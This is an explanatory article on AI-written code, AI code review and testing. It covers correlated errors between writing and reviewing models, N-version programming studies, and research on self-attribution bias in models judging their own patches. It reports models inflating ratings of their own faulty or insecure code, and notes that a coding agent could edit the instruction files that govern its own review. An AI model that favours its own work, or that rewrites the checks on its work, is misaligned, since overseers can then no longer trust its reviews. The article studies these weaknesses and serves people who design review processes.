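# Shared blind spots in AI-written code, AI code review and tests

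## How AI-written code is reviewed and tested before it ships

Before a code change reaches users, a software team usually has someone read it and runs a set of automatic tests on it. AI models now take part in both checks and also write much of the code. A language model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large body of prose and code and uses them to compute likely continuations of a text. Given the first line of a function that sorts names, for example, it can produce the rest. A coding agent is a language model with tools for searching files, editing them and running commands. A developer can type "add a dark mode to the settings page" and get back edits to a dozen files.

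In code review, someone reads a change before it joins the shared codebase. Traditionally, the reviewer is one of the author's colleagues, who might notice that a payment button stays active after the first click, so a customer could pay twice. Review usually takes place on a pull request, which is a proposal to add a set of changes, such as a dark mode, with a description and a page for comments. Merging a pull request means accepting its changes into the codebase.

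The writing model is the AI model that produced the code under review, and the reviewing model is the AI model that reads the code and reports defects or approves it. One model can fill both roles, or the two can belong to the same model family, a group of models from one developer that share a base model or much of their training, such as successive versions of Anthropic's Claude. The relation matters because any checker can have a blind spot, a kind of error that it misses repeatedly and not by chance. A second reader with the same blind spots as the author does little to catch the errors that result from them.

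### How much code AI writes and reviews

The highest figures for the share of code written by AI are self-reported by companies that build AI models. AI generated 75 percent of new code at Google by April 2026, up from 50 percent in the fall of 2025 and 25 percent in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Google says its engineers approve that code, according to Kanchwala's *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The share seems lower outside the AI laboratories, though the available figures are also older. Fortune (2026) cites a January 2026 study in *Science* that attributed to AI about 29 percent of Python functions in the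 United States on GitHub, a large site where developers store and review code.

GitHub sells an AI product, Copilot, that both writes and reviews code. In *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, from March 2026, GitHub reports that Copilot does more than one in five code reviews on the site and that over 12,000 organisations run it automatically on every pull request. For an independent count, *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) searched public GitHub records from January 2024 to mid-April 2026 for the signatures that coding agents leave in their texts and account names. They found 2.83 million agent-written pull requests, of which 248,641, or 8.8 percent, had at least one review by an AI product. The product that wrote the change also reviewed it in 208,145 of these, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269, with 4,773 pull requests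 counted in both groups because they had both kinds of review. The practice is recent. Same-product cases rose from 40 in the first quarter of 2025 to 57,080 in the third, and cross-product cases rose from 57 to 25,492.

These counts do not measure how often a model reviewed its own work or a related model's, because two products can run the same model and one product can run several. The absolute numbers are lower bounds, since many agents leave no signature and private code is not counted. The pairings of agent and reviewer do follow the design of the products. Of the Copilot-written pull requests with an AI review, 95.7 percent had one from Copilot, while those by Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, went almost entirely to other companies' reviewers. In August, GitHub (2026) replaced the limited automatic reviews of changes by Copilot's cloud agent with full ones, which removed an obstacle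 to the Copilot pairing.

### From the request to the code

In an invented example, an online shop wants its support staff to issue refunds, so a manager writes the ticket "Add a refund button to the order page." The shop has also agreed with its auditors that a second employee must approve any refund above €500. This is a business rule, meaning a requirement that comes from the organisation, its contracts or the law, and that nobody can work out from the code. Other business rules determine who may read a customer's records, or require the shop to make its pages usable for blind customers.

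When a developer hands the ticket to a coding agent, the agent starts from the developer's message, the files it opens, and any standing instructions the team keeps in project files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The agent doesn't see the agreement with the auditors unless somebody copies it in. A technical lead writing for freeCodeCamp describes a similar gap. His team had spent a quarter trying to retire an old login system, but new code kept building on it, and that code worked. The timetable for the move was in a six-month-old chat thread, and the rule that new code should use the new system was in his head.

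Instruction files could close that gap, but teams tend to use them for other things. Vaughan (2026), summarising research by Cai and colleagues, reports that 99 practitioners ranked architecture and design rules as the most important for agents, but style and formatting rules made up the largest share of the files in 83 projects.

The agent here lacks a specification, a statement of what the code must do that is made independently of the code. For the shop, it might read: "A refund returns what the customer paid, minus any earlier refund. A refund above €500 waits for a second approval." With only a one-line ticket, the agent has to supply nearly all of that.

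### What the tests establish

The agent now writes the button, the function behind it and some tests. A unit test runs one small piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. For example, a test might refund an €80 order and check that the shop sends back €80. The expected result, here €80, is called the test oracle. An agent that writes the tests also chooses the oracles, and it can take them from the ticket, the instruction files or the code it has just written.

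A passing test suite shows that the code produced the results the tests expect, on the inputs they contain and in the environment where they ran. It doesn't establish how the code handles other inputs or whether the expected results are right. For example, a suite that refunds orders of €20, €80 and €499 will pass whether or not the code holds back a refund of €900.

In *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, Osmani (2026) describes developers working alone who read only the key parts of an agent's code and rely heavily on tests, which AI also helps write, to catch the rest. He says the careful ones still run the finished application and click through it by hand. In teams, he finds that an AI reviewer makes the first pass and a person signs off.

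### What the reviewing model reads

The agent opens a pull request and often writes its description as well. A reviewer mainly gets the diff, the list of lines that the change adds and removes. In *Party of One for Code Review!*, the programmer Kent Beck says review still serves two purposes when AI writes the code, one of which is to compare what he asked for with what the code does (a vendor of AI review sponsored the newsletter). A reviewer can make that comparison only if it has the request, and the main products differ in whether they provide it.

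Anthropic's product runs several agents in parallel over the diff and the surrounding code, each looking for a different class of defect. A further step checks their findings against the code's behaviour to remove false alarms, and the product posts the rest as comments on the relevant lines. Anthropic's *Code Review* names two instruction files that guide the agents: CLAUDE.md, which the company's coding agent also reads, and REVIEW.md, which is only for reviews and takes precedence. It does not mention the ticket behind the change. A team can give the reviewer business rules by writing them into these files, and Anthropic's sample REVIEW.md includes one, an instruction to check that database queries stay within the data of the customer organisation that makes them. By default the product looks for bugs that would break a running service and does not flag missing tests, so the absence of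 a €900 test would not by itself prompt a comment.

OpenAI's reviewer, Codex, reads the diff and follows guidelines in AGENTS.md. On GitHub, it posts only findings at its two highest priority levels, according to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*.

Copilot can see the original request by reading the tickets that a pull request links to. GitHub says this helps expose code that looks reasonable in isolation but does not match the project's requirements. If a team has connected outside systems, Copilot is more likely to consult them when the description includes a ticket number, according to GitHub's documentation. Someone has to add the link or number, and it provides only what the ticket contains, which in the shop's case is eight words about a button.

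Since July 2026, Copilot's reviewer has taken its instructions from the branch under review, which holds the proposed version of the project, instead of from the accepted version. GitHub (2026) presents this as a way for teams to try out new instructions before merging them. It also means that a pull request can change the instructions for its own review, and a coding agent allowed to edit the instruction files could do the same.

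Written rules seem to change what a reviewer finds. Srikanth (2026), in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, reports an OpenAI test that mixed harmless changes with changes that broke a project's known rules. Reviews with the written rules produced 98 percent of the required findings, compared with 58.3 percent for reviews without them. The exact gap deserves little weight because OpenAI built the test itself and the post does not give the test's size. It is still plausible that written rules help, because some violations look wrong on general grounds but others look like routine cleanup unless the reviewer has the rule. Srikanth gives the example of a one-line change that renames an internal message. The code still compiles, but another service that listens for the old name would stop receiving the message. Written rules may not always be applied, however, and GitHub cautions that Copilot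 may not follow every instruction every time.

### What a passing review establishes

A review with no findings shows only that one reviewer, given its inputs and reporting threshold, reported no defect. This is weaker evidence than a passing test, which shows that the code produced a particular expected result. An empty review looks the same whether the code was sound or the model missed a defect, and GitHub reports that Copilot posts no comments in 29 percent of its reviews.

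The published accuracy figures mostly concern false alarms. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that Anthropic's engineers mark less than 1 percent of its reviewer's findings as incorrect, but this figure does not measure how many defects the reviewer missed. From a retrospective test, Anthropic estimates that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai, which implies that it would have missed about two-thirds. These were hard cases, since all of the bugs had already passed the checks in place at the time. Anthropic also attributes the code to its engineers, so the result does not measure how well Claude finds its own mistakes.

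### Who approves the merge

GitHub lets a project block merging until the tests pass and a set number of reviewers approve. Most AI reviews don't count towards that number. Anthropic's reviewer always returns a neutral result, and its launch post describes approval as "a human call". Copilot leaves a comment by default, but an organisation can configure it to approve, according to GitHub's documentation. Srikanth also calls Codex an additional reviewer and leaves hard enforcement to tests and required approvals.

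How much of a change the human approver examines is harder to establish. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined the histories of public GitHub projects. In mid-2025 more than half of the merged agent-written pull requests had no human review, but by early 2026 the share had fallen towards the level for human-written ones, about 14 percent. However, for 40.1 percent of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5 percent. Agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. The researchers warn that other defensible choices can also reverse their trends. A colleague reviewing the change may not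 know what was requested, as the developer does, so Osmani recommends that every pull request open with its intent in a sentence or two, followed by proof that the change works, its risk, the parts that AI wrote, and the places where a person should look most closely.

An error in the shop's refund button can still get through in three ways. First, the writing model may overlook that an employee can click twice and pay the customer twice, and the reviewing model may overlook it too. An error that one model makes and the other fails to report is a joint miss. Second, a test may repeat the code's mistake. If the code refunds the list price to a customer who bought at a discount, and the agent takes the expected amount from that code, the test passes on the faulty version and would fail on a corrected one. Third, if nobody stated the rule about second approvals, a €900 refund can go out without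 one even though every test passed and no reviewer objected.

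## Why the writing model and the reviewing model fail on the same problems

A review catches an error only if the reviewing model succeeds where the writing model failed. How often that happens depends on each model's failure rate and on whether the two tend to fail on the same tasks. Software engineers began studying shared failures in human-written programs decades ago, and researchers have now repeated some of that work with language models.

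### How to calculate joint misses

Suppose a writing model makes an error on 6.8 percent of its tasks, and a reviewing model misses 17 percent of the errors in a test set. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate that both models fail on about 1.2 percent of tasks. This estimate is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that the writing model's error on a task gives no information about whether the reviewing model would miss it.

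Tasks differ in difficulty, however. An easy one might be a new label on the refund button, and a hard one the handling of two refund requests that arrive at the same moment. In an invented example, 90 percent of tasks are easy. On these the writing model errs 2 percent of the time and the reviewing model misses 10 percent of errors. On the hard tasks the rates are 50 and 80 percent. For 1,000 tasks, this gives:

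| | Tasks | Errors by the writing model | Errors that the reviewing model misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 18 | 1.8 |
| Hard | 100 | 50 | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 68 | 41.8 |

The joint miss rate is 4.2 percent, more than three times the predicted 1.2 percent. The reviewing model misses 61 percent of the writing model's errors.

The reviewing model's average miss rate is nevertheless 17 percent. If a tester planted one error in each of the 1,000 tasks, it would miss 90 on the easy tasks and 80 on the hard ones. But nearly three-quarters of the writing model's errors fall on the hard tasks, where the reviewing model is weakest. A reviewer's score on planted bugs can therefore be correct and still be a poor guide to how many of a particular writing model's errors the reviewer will catch.

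The general formula adds one term to the product:

joint miss rate = (average error rate × average miss rate) + covariance

The covariance measures how far the two rates rise and fall together from task to task. On each task, each rate differs from its average by some amount, and the covariance is the average of the product of these two differences over all tasks. In the example, the product of the two average rates is 1.2 percent and the covariance is 3.0 percent. The covariance is zero if the failures are independent, and it would be negative if the reviewing model failed least often on the tasks where the writing model fails most often.

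In this example, the two models fail independently among the easy tasks and among the hard ones, so the excess joint misses come entirely from the mixture of difficulties and would occur even if the models were dissimilar. Models can also share misconceptions, for instance because both learned the same mistaken habit from the same public code. The reviewing model would then miss the errors that the writing model makes, and joint misses could rise from 42 towards the maximum of 68, at which point the review catches nothing. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), a paper on AI code review, hypothesizes something close to that extreme. It argues that two models from one family share their architecture, training text and reward signal, so if the reviewer has no outside specification, the joint miss rate approaches the miss rate of either model alone.

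The two causes call for different remedies. A reviewing model from another developer should catch many of the errors that both models miss because of shared misconceptions. But if the cause is difficulty, a different reviewer that finds the same tasks hard would still miss about 42 of the 68 errors.

### Human programmers and N-version programming

In N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in 1978, several teams write the same program from one specification so that the versions can catch each other's errors. All the versions run on each input, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. Engineers took the idea from hardware, where a spare part can take over when another wears out. By the mid-1980s the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by too much.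 Comparing outputs can't detect an error that both programs make in the same way.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at a university in Virginia and eighteen at one in California, each wrote a program from the same specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, gave each student fifteen worked cases for debugging, and accepted each program only after it passed its own set of 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on one million further tests and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been run on several million.

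The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 126 such tests, which is about 100 standard deviations lower. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

A competent reader could easily make some of the shared errors too. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact mathematics but not with the limited precision of a computer. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one programmer remembered the case where the angle between them is 180 degrees or the case where it is zero, but not both. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first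 failed every time the second did.

A shared background doesn't seem to explain the pattern. In a preliminary analysis, every fault found in more than one program appeared in programs from both universities. The researchers also did not think that any of the shared faults came from the specification, which they had rewritten after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities. They suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others. When they asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were strikingly similar. They also suggest that compilers and tests tend to remove the faults peculiar to one program and leave the common ones. Something similar may happen with AI-written code, since a reviewing model often sees a change only after the agent has run the tests and fixed the faults they exposed.

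The experiment used a single problem and short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines. Most of the programmers had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees, although the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also contained several of the shared faults. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the work, and Knight and Leveson objected in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed it. The original paper claims only that calculations that assume versions fail independently can overestimate the reliability of using multiple versions, not that multiple versions are useless.

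### Varying difficulty as a sufficient cause

A mathematical account of such results already existed. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA report, imagined a large population of programmers who could write a given program. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of them whose program would fail on it. A program picked at random then fails with probability equal to the average of θ over all inputs. Two programs picked separately fail on the same input with probability θ(x)², and the average of θ² is equal to the square of the average plus the variance of θ:

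probability that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

This variance corresponds to the covariance in the formula for joint misses. Separately written programs fail independently only if every input is equally difficult, because the variance is zero only then. Eckhardt and Lee thought this condition unlikely to hold for most software.

Two coins can give correlated results even if neither influences the other. In one example, each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If someone chooses the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if they were independent. This happens because the condition affects both coins, as a hard task affects both a writing model and a reviewing model.

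The consequences are much larger when failures are rare. Eckhardt and Lee considered a population in which the average program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. In this population, 99 percent of inputs cause no failures in any program, and even the worst inputs make only a tenth of the programs fail. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would cut the failure rate by a factor of more than 100,000. In their model it fell by a factor of about 100. Bringing the failure rate below one in a billion would take seventeen versions, compared with five if failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee assumed this distribution for illustration, since they had no data from which to estimate a real one.

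Their model also shows that adding voters makes a majority vote more likely to be wrong on inputs where more than half the population fails. The same would apply to a panel of reviewing models that decided by majority whether a change was sound. A panel that acted whenever any one model reported a problem would avoid this, but it would also act on every false alarm.

### Programs written by language models

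A second human team costs about as much as the first, whereas a second program from a language model costs very little. This has revived interest in N-version programming, and with it the question of whether the versions fail independently. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. The models included GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the openly available GPT-OSS, but none of the largest frontier systems. The three prompts were a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Five attempts at each combination of model, language and prompt gave 900 programs per problem.

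The researchers started from 1,651 problems and removed those with short solutions and those too easy or too hard to show any pattern. For each remaining problem, they prepared ten ordinary tests and an average of about 21 edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. They took the expected outputs from human-written solutions. They discarded the 40.8 percent of programs that failed three basic tests, because a program that hardly works reveals little about shared errors.

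To compare two programs, they counted how many tests both failed. If one program fails F₁ of T tests and the other fails F₂, independence predicts E = F₁F₂/T shared failures. They then calculated how many standard deviations the observed number O lies above that:

Z = (O − E) / √V, where V = F₁F₂(T − F₁)(T − F₂) / (T²(T − 1))

For example, if each program fails three of ten tests, E is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.7. If both fail the same three tests, they share 3 failures, so Z is (3 − 0.9)/0.7, or 3. A value near zero indicates independence, and a negative value means the programs tend to fail on different tests.

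The average Z on ordinary tests was 2.04, and in a typical problem about two-thirds of the pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance. On edge cases the average rose to 3.39. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that programs' failures overlap more on difficult inputs. That may be right, but part of the rise comes from the formula, because the highest possible Z grows with the number of tests. Two programs with identical failures score 3 on ten tests and about 4.4 on twenty.

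The score for overlap in failures was only 0.36 higher on ordinary tests, and 0.78 higher on edge cases, when two programs came from the same model than when they came from different models. Most of the overlap therefore also occurred between different models. Some pairs overlapped much less than others. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 0.80, while two weak models, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, averaged 2.40. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

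The researchers then simulated majority votes among the programs and compared the improvement with what would be expected if the programs failed independently. Votes among three programs achieved 43% of that improvement, and votes among five achieved 44%. Average reliability, the chance of passing every test for a problem, rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 with three and 0.91 with five. These rounded figures imply that independent failures would have raised it to roughly 0.95. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved 27% of the possible improvement with three programs and 24% with five, compared with 44% when they came from at least two models. Even the strongest pairing, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS, reached a reliability of 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 of GPT-OSS alone.

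*X-Coder* (2026) reports a test on 500 coding tasks in which models voted on the correct outputs for test inputs. It likewise concludes that voting across model families reduces shared errors but cannot rule them out.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs from fifteen problems by hand. In some problems the overlap was obvious. For one of them, many programs counted through a range step by step instead of using a short formula, and they all ran out of time on the same large inputs. In other problems the faults looked more varied than they were. For a problem about which values on a grid were connected, the 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They relied on overall quantities such as the size of the grid and ignored where the values lay. Counting shared test failures can miss a common misconception like this.

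The Z statistic treats all tests as equally likely to fail, so a few hard tests can raise it even if the models have no misconceptions in common. The researchers separated ordinary tests from edge cases to reduce this effect, but difficulty still varies within each group. Comparing same-model pairs with different-model pairs is more informative, because both are run on the same tests. This comparison suggests that changing the model helps but leaves much of the problem in place. The tasks were also unusually well specified, which the researchers regard as a best case for independence. In ordinary software, the models could also misinterpret vague requirements in the same way.

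### When both models are wrong, how often do they agree?

Two models that fail on the same problem may still give different wrong answers, and the disagreement shows that at least one of them is wrong. If they give the same wrong answer, the agreement looks like confirmation. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models agree on a wrong answer, using published multiple-choice results from Hugging Face (349 models, 12,032 questions) and Stanford's Helm project (71 models, 14,042 questions). For each pair of models, they took the questions both had answered wrongly and counted how often both had chosen the same wrong option.

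On Helm the average was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent if models chose randomly among the wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5 percent of pairs on Helm exceeded the chance rate.

Kim and colleagues also estimated how much more two models agree when they share a developer or a base architecture. A shared developer added 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 on Hugging Face. A shared base architecture, which they could identify only on Hugging Face, added another 7.6. These effects are real but small compared with the agreement between models with no such connection, which was about 60 percent on Helm and 40 percent on Hugging Face. In a third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions, they could not distinguish the effect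 of a shared developer from zero. If these results carry over to code, using a reviewer from another developer would avoid only a small part of the errors that models have in common.

In the test closest to code review in their study, Kim and colleagues treated one model's answers as the answer key and marked the other models against it. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it counted their wrong answers as correct whenever the marking model had made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from the same developer as the marking model. A reviewing model that works out its own solution and compares it with the code could go wrong in the same way.

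Some of the agreement comes from faulty questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024), an earlier study of 37 models, also found that every pair chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models picked the same option and were marked wrong. Six of those questions had a wrong official answer or more than one correct option. Bradley considers such questions exceptional, and they are too few to explain agreement on thousands of others.

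### Whether better models fail more alike

Even if models make fewer errors as they improve, review may not become easier, because the remaining errors may increasingly be ones that all good models make. Kim and colleagues found evidence of this. On Helm, when both models in a pair were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement on wrong answers rose by about 13 points, a much larger increase than that associated with sharing a developer. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy added about 5 points. They note that Goel and colleagues (2025), using another measure of similarity, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

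Nogueira and colleagues report what looks like the opposite. In their experiment, the stronger models' errors overlapped less with those of other models, apparently because the stronger models avoided simple errors that the weaker ones shared. Of the 254 programs that timed out on the step-by-step counting problem, 209 came from four models, and none came from the strongest.

The two findings are compatible because they describe different comparisons. Nogueira and colleagues mostly compare a strong model with weaker ones, and the weaker models fail different tests because they still make basic mistakes that the strong model avoids. The effect Kim and colleagues found is largest when both models are accurate, which is more relevant to a team that uses one leading model to write code and another to review it. Flawed questions may explain part of that effect, though. Accurate models answer most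 sound questions correctly, so faulty answer keys probably account for a larger share of their recorded errors, and good models should agree on those questions.

Among the strongest models, errors still overlapped heavily between separate attempts by the same model. On edge cases, the overlap score for two programs by GPT-OSS was 1.47 higher than for one by GPT-OSS and one by another model, about twice the average difference. A stronger model may therefore fail differently from weaker models but still repeat its own errors, which matters when the same model writes and reviews the code.

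### From solving problems to reviewing code

All of these studies measure whether models fail on the same problems when they try to solve them. A reviewing model starts with a proposed solution. That could help, since it is often easier to notice a missing check in existing code than to remember it while writing, but a plausible draft may also lead the reviewer into the same mistaken approach. The figures for voting don't apply directly to review either, because a vote needs most of the programs to be right, while a review can succeed if a single reader spots the error.

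*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct indication. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote solutions to 116 programming problems. Each model then reviewed its own drafts and the other model's, with the problem statement but without running the code, and returned a final program. The researchers counted how many wrong drafts became correct.

Each model did worse on the problems the other had got wrong than on the whole set, as we would expect from the covariance term. Working alone, Claude failed on 9 percent of all the problems, but when it reviewed GPT-5.5's 33 wrong drafts, it left 7 (21 percent) uncorrected. GPT-5.5 failed on 28 percent of the problems alone and left 7 of Claude's 10 wrong drafts uncorrected. When the models reviewed their own wrong drafts, 12 of GPT-5.5's and 7 of Claude's were still wrong afterwards.

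These counts are small, and an uncorrected draft doesn't always mean that both models missed the error, since the reviewer may have noticed it and failed to fix it. The counts also don't clearly show that a model is worse at reviewing its own drafts. GPT-5.5 left more of its own errors in place than Claude did, but Claude was the stronger model overall, and the two reviewers did equally well on Claude's drafts. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a later experiment on review by a different model, reports how far the defects found by different reviewers overlap, but calls this a descriptive comparison, not a test of whether their errors are correlated.

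Most of the evidence that shared training affects checking as well as solving comes from tasks other than coding. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested 21 models on both solving problems and checking solutions. Models that were better at solving accepted wrong solutions from themselves or their own family more often, but accepted wrong solutions from other families slightly less often. A bias towards their own work could contribute to this result, alongside shared misconceptions.

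*Verification Mirage* (2026) controls more carefully for simpler explanations of why a model misses its own errors. Checking models judged the same set of wrong answers, which six models had given to questions about medical images. Each check took place in a new conversation that didn't reveal which model had written the answer. The analysis accounted for how lenient each checker was in general and how hard each model's errors were to spot. Checkers still had higher odds of accepting a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves. A similar experiment on code would need several reviewing models to judge the same real errors from several writing models.

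Some results suggest that different models don't all miss the same problems. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) planted defects in a short specification and asked models from several companies to find them. Three models from other companies found nearly the same defects as the Claude model. Grok missed an outdated reference to a ticket in all three runs, and another company's model had a different blind spot. Together, the models found every defect. The paper treats this as direct evidence against shared blind spots, at least for its own test material.

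The result is useful but limited, because the models found almost all the defects and so had few chances to miss the same ones. Planted defects also measure something closer to the 17 percent in the worked example than to the 61 percent, since nobody chose them to match the errors that models tend to make. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a study of AI reviewers for hardware designs, found that artificial bugs hid weaknesses in the reviewers that real bugs exposed. It also found an apparent blind spot that came from mistakes in the simulation used to label the designs. It recommends that teams combine different models, or settle disagreements by simulation, rather than ask one model several times.

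## How a model judges code that it wrote itself

Suppose the model that wrote the shop's refund button also reviews it, and the review does not mention that a second click pays the customer twice. The model may lack the knowledge and would answer wrongly even if asked what a second click does. It may have the knowledge but not apply it unasked, in which case the same question would bring out a correct explanation. Or it may rate the code more favorably because the code appears in the conversation as its own earlier output. It would then report the fault if someone pasted the same code into a new conversation.

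All three causes produce the same empty review. To tell them apart, a tester has to change one thing at a time, either the question or the way the code reaches the model.

### The same patch in a new conversation and as a follow-up

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested the third cause in *Self-Attribution Bias*. They selected tasks that a weaker model had failed to solve from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source Python projects. The model under test wrote a patch (a set of edits to the existing code), and the benchmark's tests showed whether it worked.

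The model then rated the patch's correctness on a ten-point scale in three arrangements. In the baseline, the patch was in a user's message in a new conversation, with nothing to suggest who had written it. In the same-turn arrangement, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single reply. In the next-turn arrangement, the patch was the model's previous message, and the user then asked for a rating. Khullar and colleagues call it self-attribution bias when a model rates the same work more favourably in the same-turn or next-turn arrangement than in the baseline.

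They used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the ratings separated passing patches from failing ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline, which used a new conversation, 0.89 in the same turn and 0.92 in the next turn. This means the ratings put about 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order in the baseline, 11 in the same turn and 8 in the next.

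A uniform rise in the ratings could not have caused this. Suppose a model rates two passing patches 7 and 9, and two failing ones 3 and 6. If each passing patch is paired with each failing one, the passing patch has the higher rating in all four pairs, so the AUROC is 1. Adding a point to every rating doesn't change it. But if only the failing patches rise, to 5 and 8, one pair is in the wrong order and the AUROC drops to 0.75. The real ratings also rose more for incorrect code than for correct code. If a team rejected every patch rated below 7, the failing patch that rose from 6 to 8 would now be accepted.

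The study covered ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and each showed the bias in at least some settings. The three AUROC figures seem to describe GPT-5 rating its own patches, not an average over the ten models. Claude Sonnet 4 still had an AUROC of 0.99 when it rated GPT-5's patches presented as its own previous message. The format alone therefore doesn't explain the result, and the bias was strongest when the model had written the patch itself. A developer who tests a reviewing model on a fixed set of other people's patches could miss the bias.

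Saying outright who wrote the code had little effect. When the researchers presented insecure patches in a new conversation and changed only the stated author, a model's average risk rating typically moved by less than half a point out of ten. However, models were more willing to approve insecure patches that appeared as their own earlier output. More reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias in Claude Sonnet 4, the only model for which the researchers varied the amount of reasoning.

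Telling a model who wrote a text can affect its judgment more when the text isn't code. In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven models answered questions and then read counterarguments. They changed their answers 7.1 percentage points more often on average when the prompt said the counterargument came from their own earlier output. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also reports that authorship labels shift models' scores in both directions.

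The baseline of 0.99 is high compared with other evidence on code review. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, for example, GPT-5.5 left about a third of its own wrong drafts uncorrected. The drop between arrangements is therefore probably a better guide than the absolute values. Khullar and colleagues also used short, simple prompts and did not study long sessions in which an agent makes many edits and works from summaries of the earlier ones. The bias could be larger or smaller in such sessions.

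### Self-preference and the self-correction blind spot

Two older lines of research are close to this finding but measured something else. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) showed that GPT-4 could recognise its own writing, and linked this ability to self-preference, the tendency of a model to favour its own writing. Self-preference involves a choice between different texts, so a model may favour its own text because that text is better. Differences in quality can't explain self-attribution bias, because it concerns the same text presented in two ways.

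Later work has found other explanations for much of the apparent self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a model that answers a question wrongly may also be uncertain when judging other answers to it, and may pick its own by chance. To test this, they replaced the model's wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model. Across 16 models and nine datasets, much of the apparent favouritism remained even though none of the answers was the model's own. They attribute 89.6 percent of measured self-preference to this uncertainty, but the paper's abstract and introduction define the figure differently, so "most" is a safer reading. Some bias remained after they controlled for the uncertainty.

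The evidence on code is mixed. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own solutions over DeepSeek's 75 percent of the time, but Gemini and DeepSeek also chose Claude's solutions in about 64 percent of the same comparisons. Much of the difference came from a preference for documented code, and no significant self-preference remained after the researchers normalised the code. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), however, found stronger self-preference on programming problems where the judging model recognised the output as its own.

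Removing the author's name from a pull request would probably do little to reduce a model's bias when it judges its own code. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that hiding the models' identities removed only about 8 percent of the bias.

The other line of research concerns mistakes that a model corrects in a user's message but not in its own reply. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put the same mistake in either the user's message or the model's reply, mostly in arithmetic and mathematics problems, and let the model continue. Tsui calls the relative drop in correct answers when the mistake is in the model's own reply the self-correction blind spot. For example, if a model reaches the right answer 80 percent of the time after a user's mistake and 28 percent of the time after its own, the blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65 percent. The average across 14 openly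 available models was 64.5 percent.

These models could evidently correct the mistakes, since adding the word "Wait" after a model's own mistake reduced the gap by 89.3 percent. Tsui attributes the problem to training examples, which mostly show polished answers and seldom show a model correcting itself. Models trained to reason at length had a small gap or none. This seems to conflict with the finding that more reasoning did not help Claude Sonnet 4, but the two tests measure different things, and a model may correct a mistake while working out an answer yet still overrate a finished patch.

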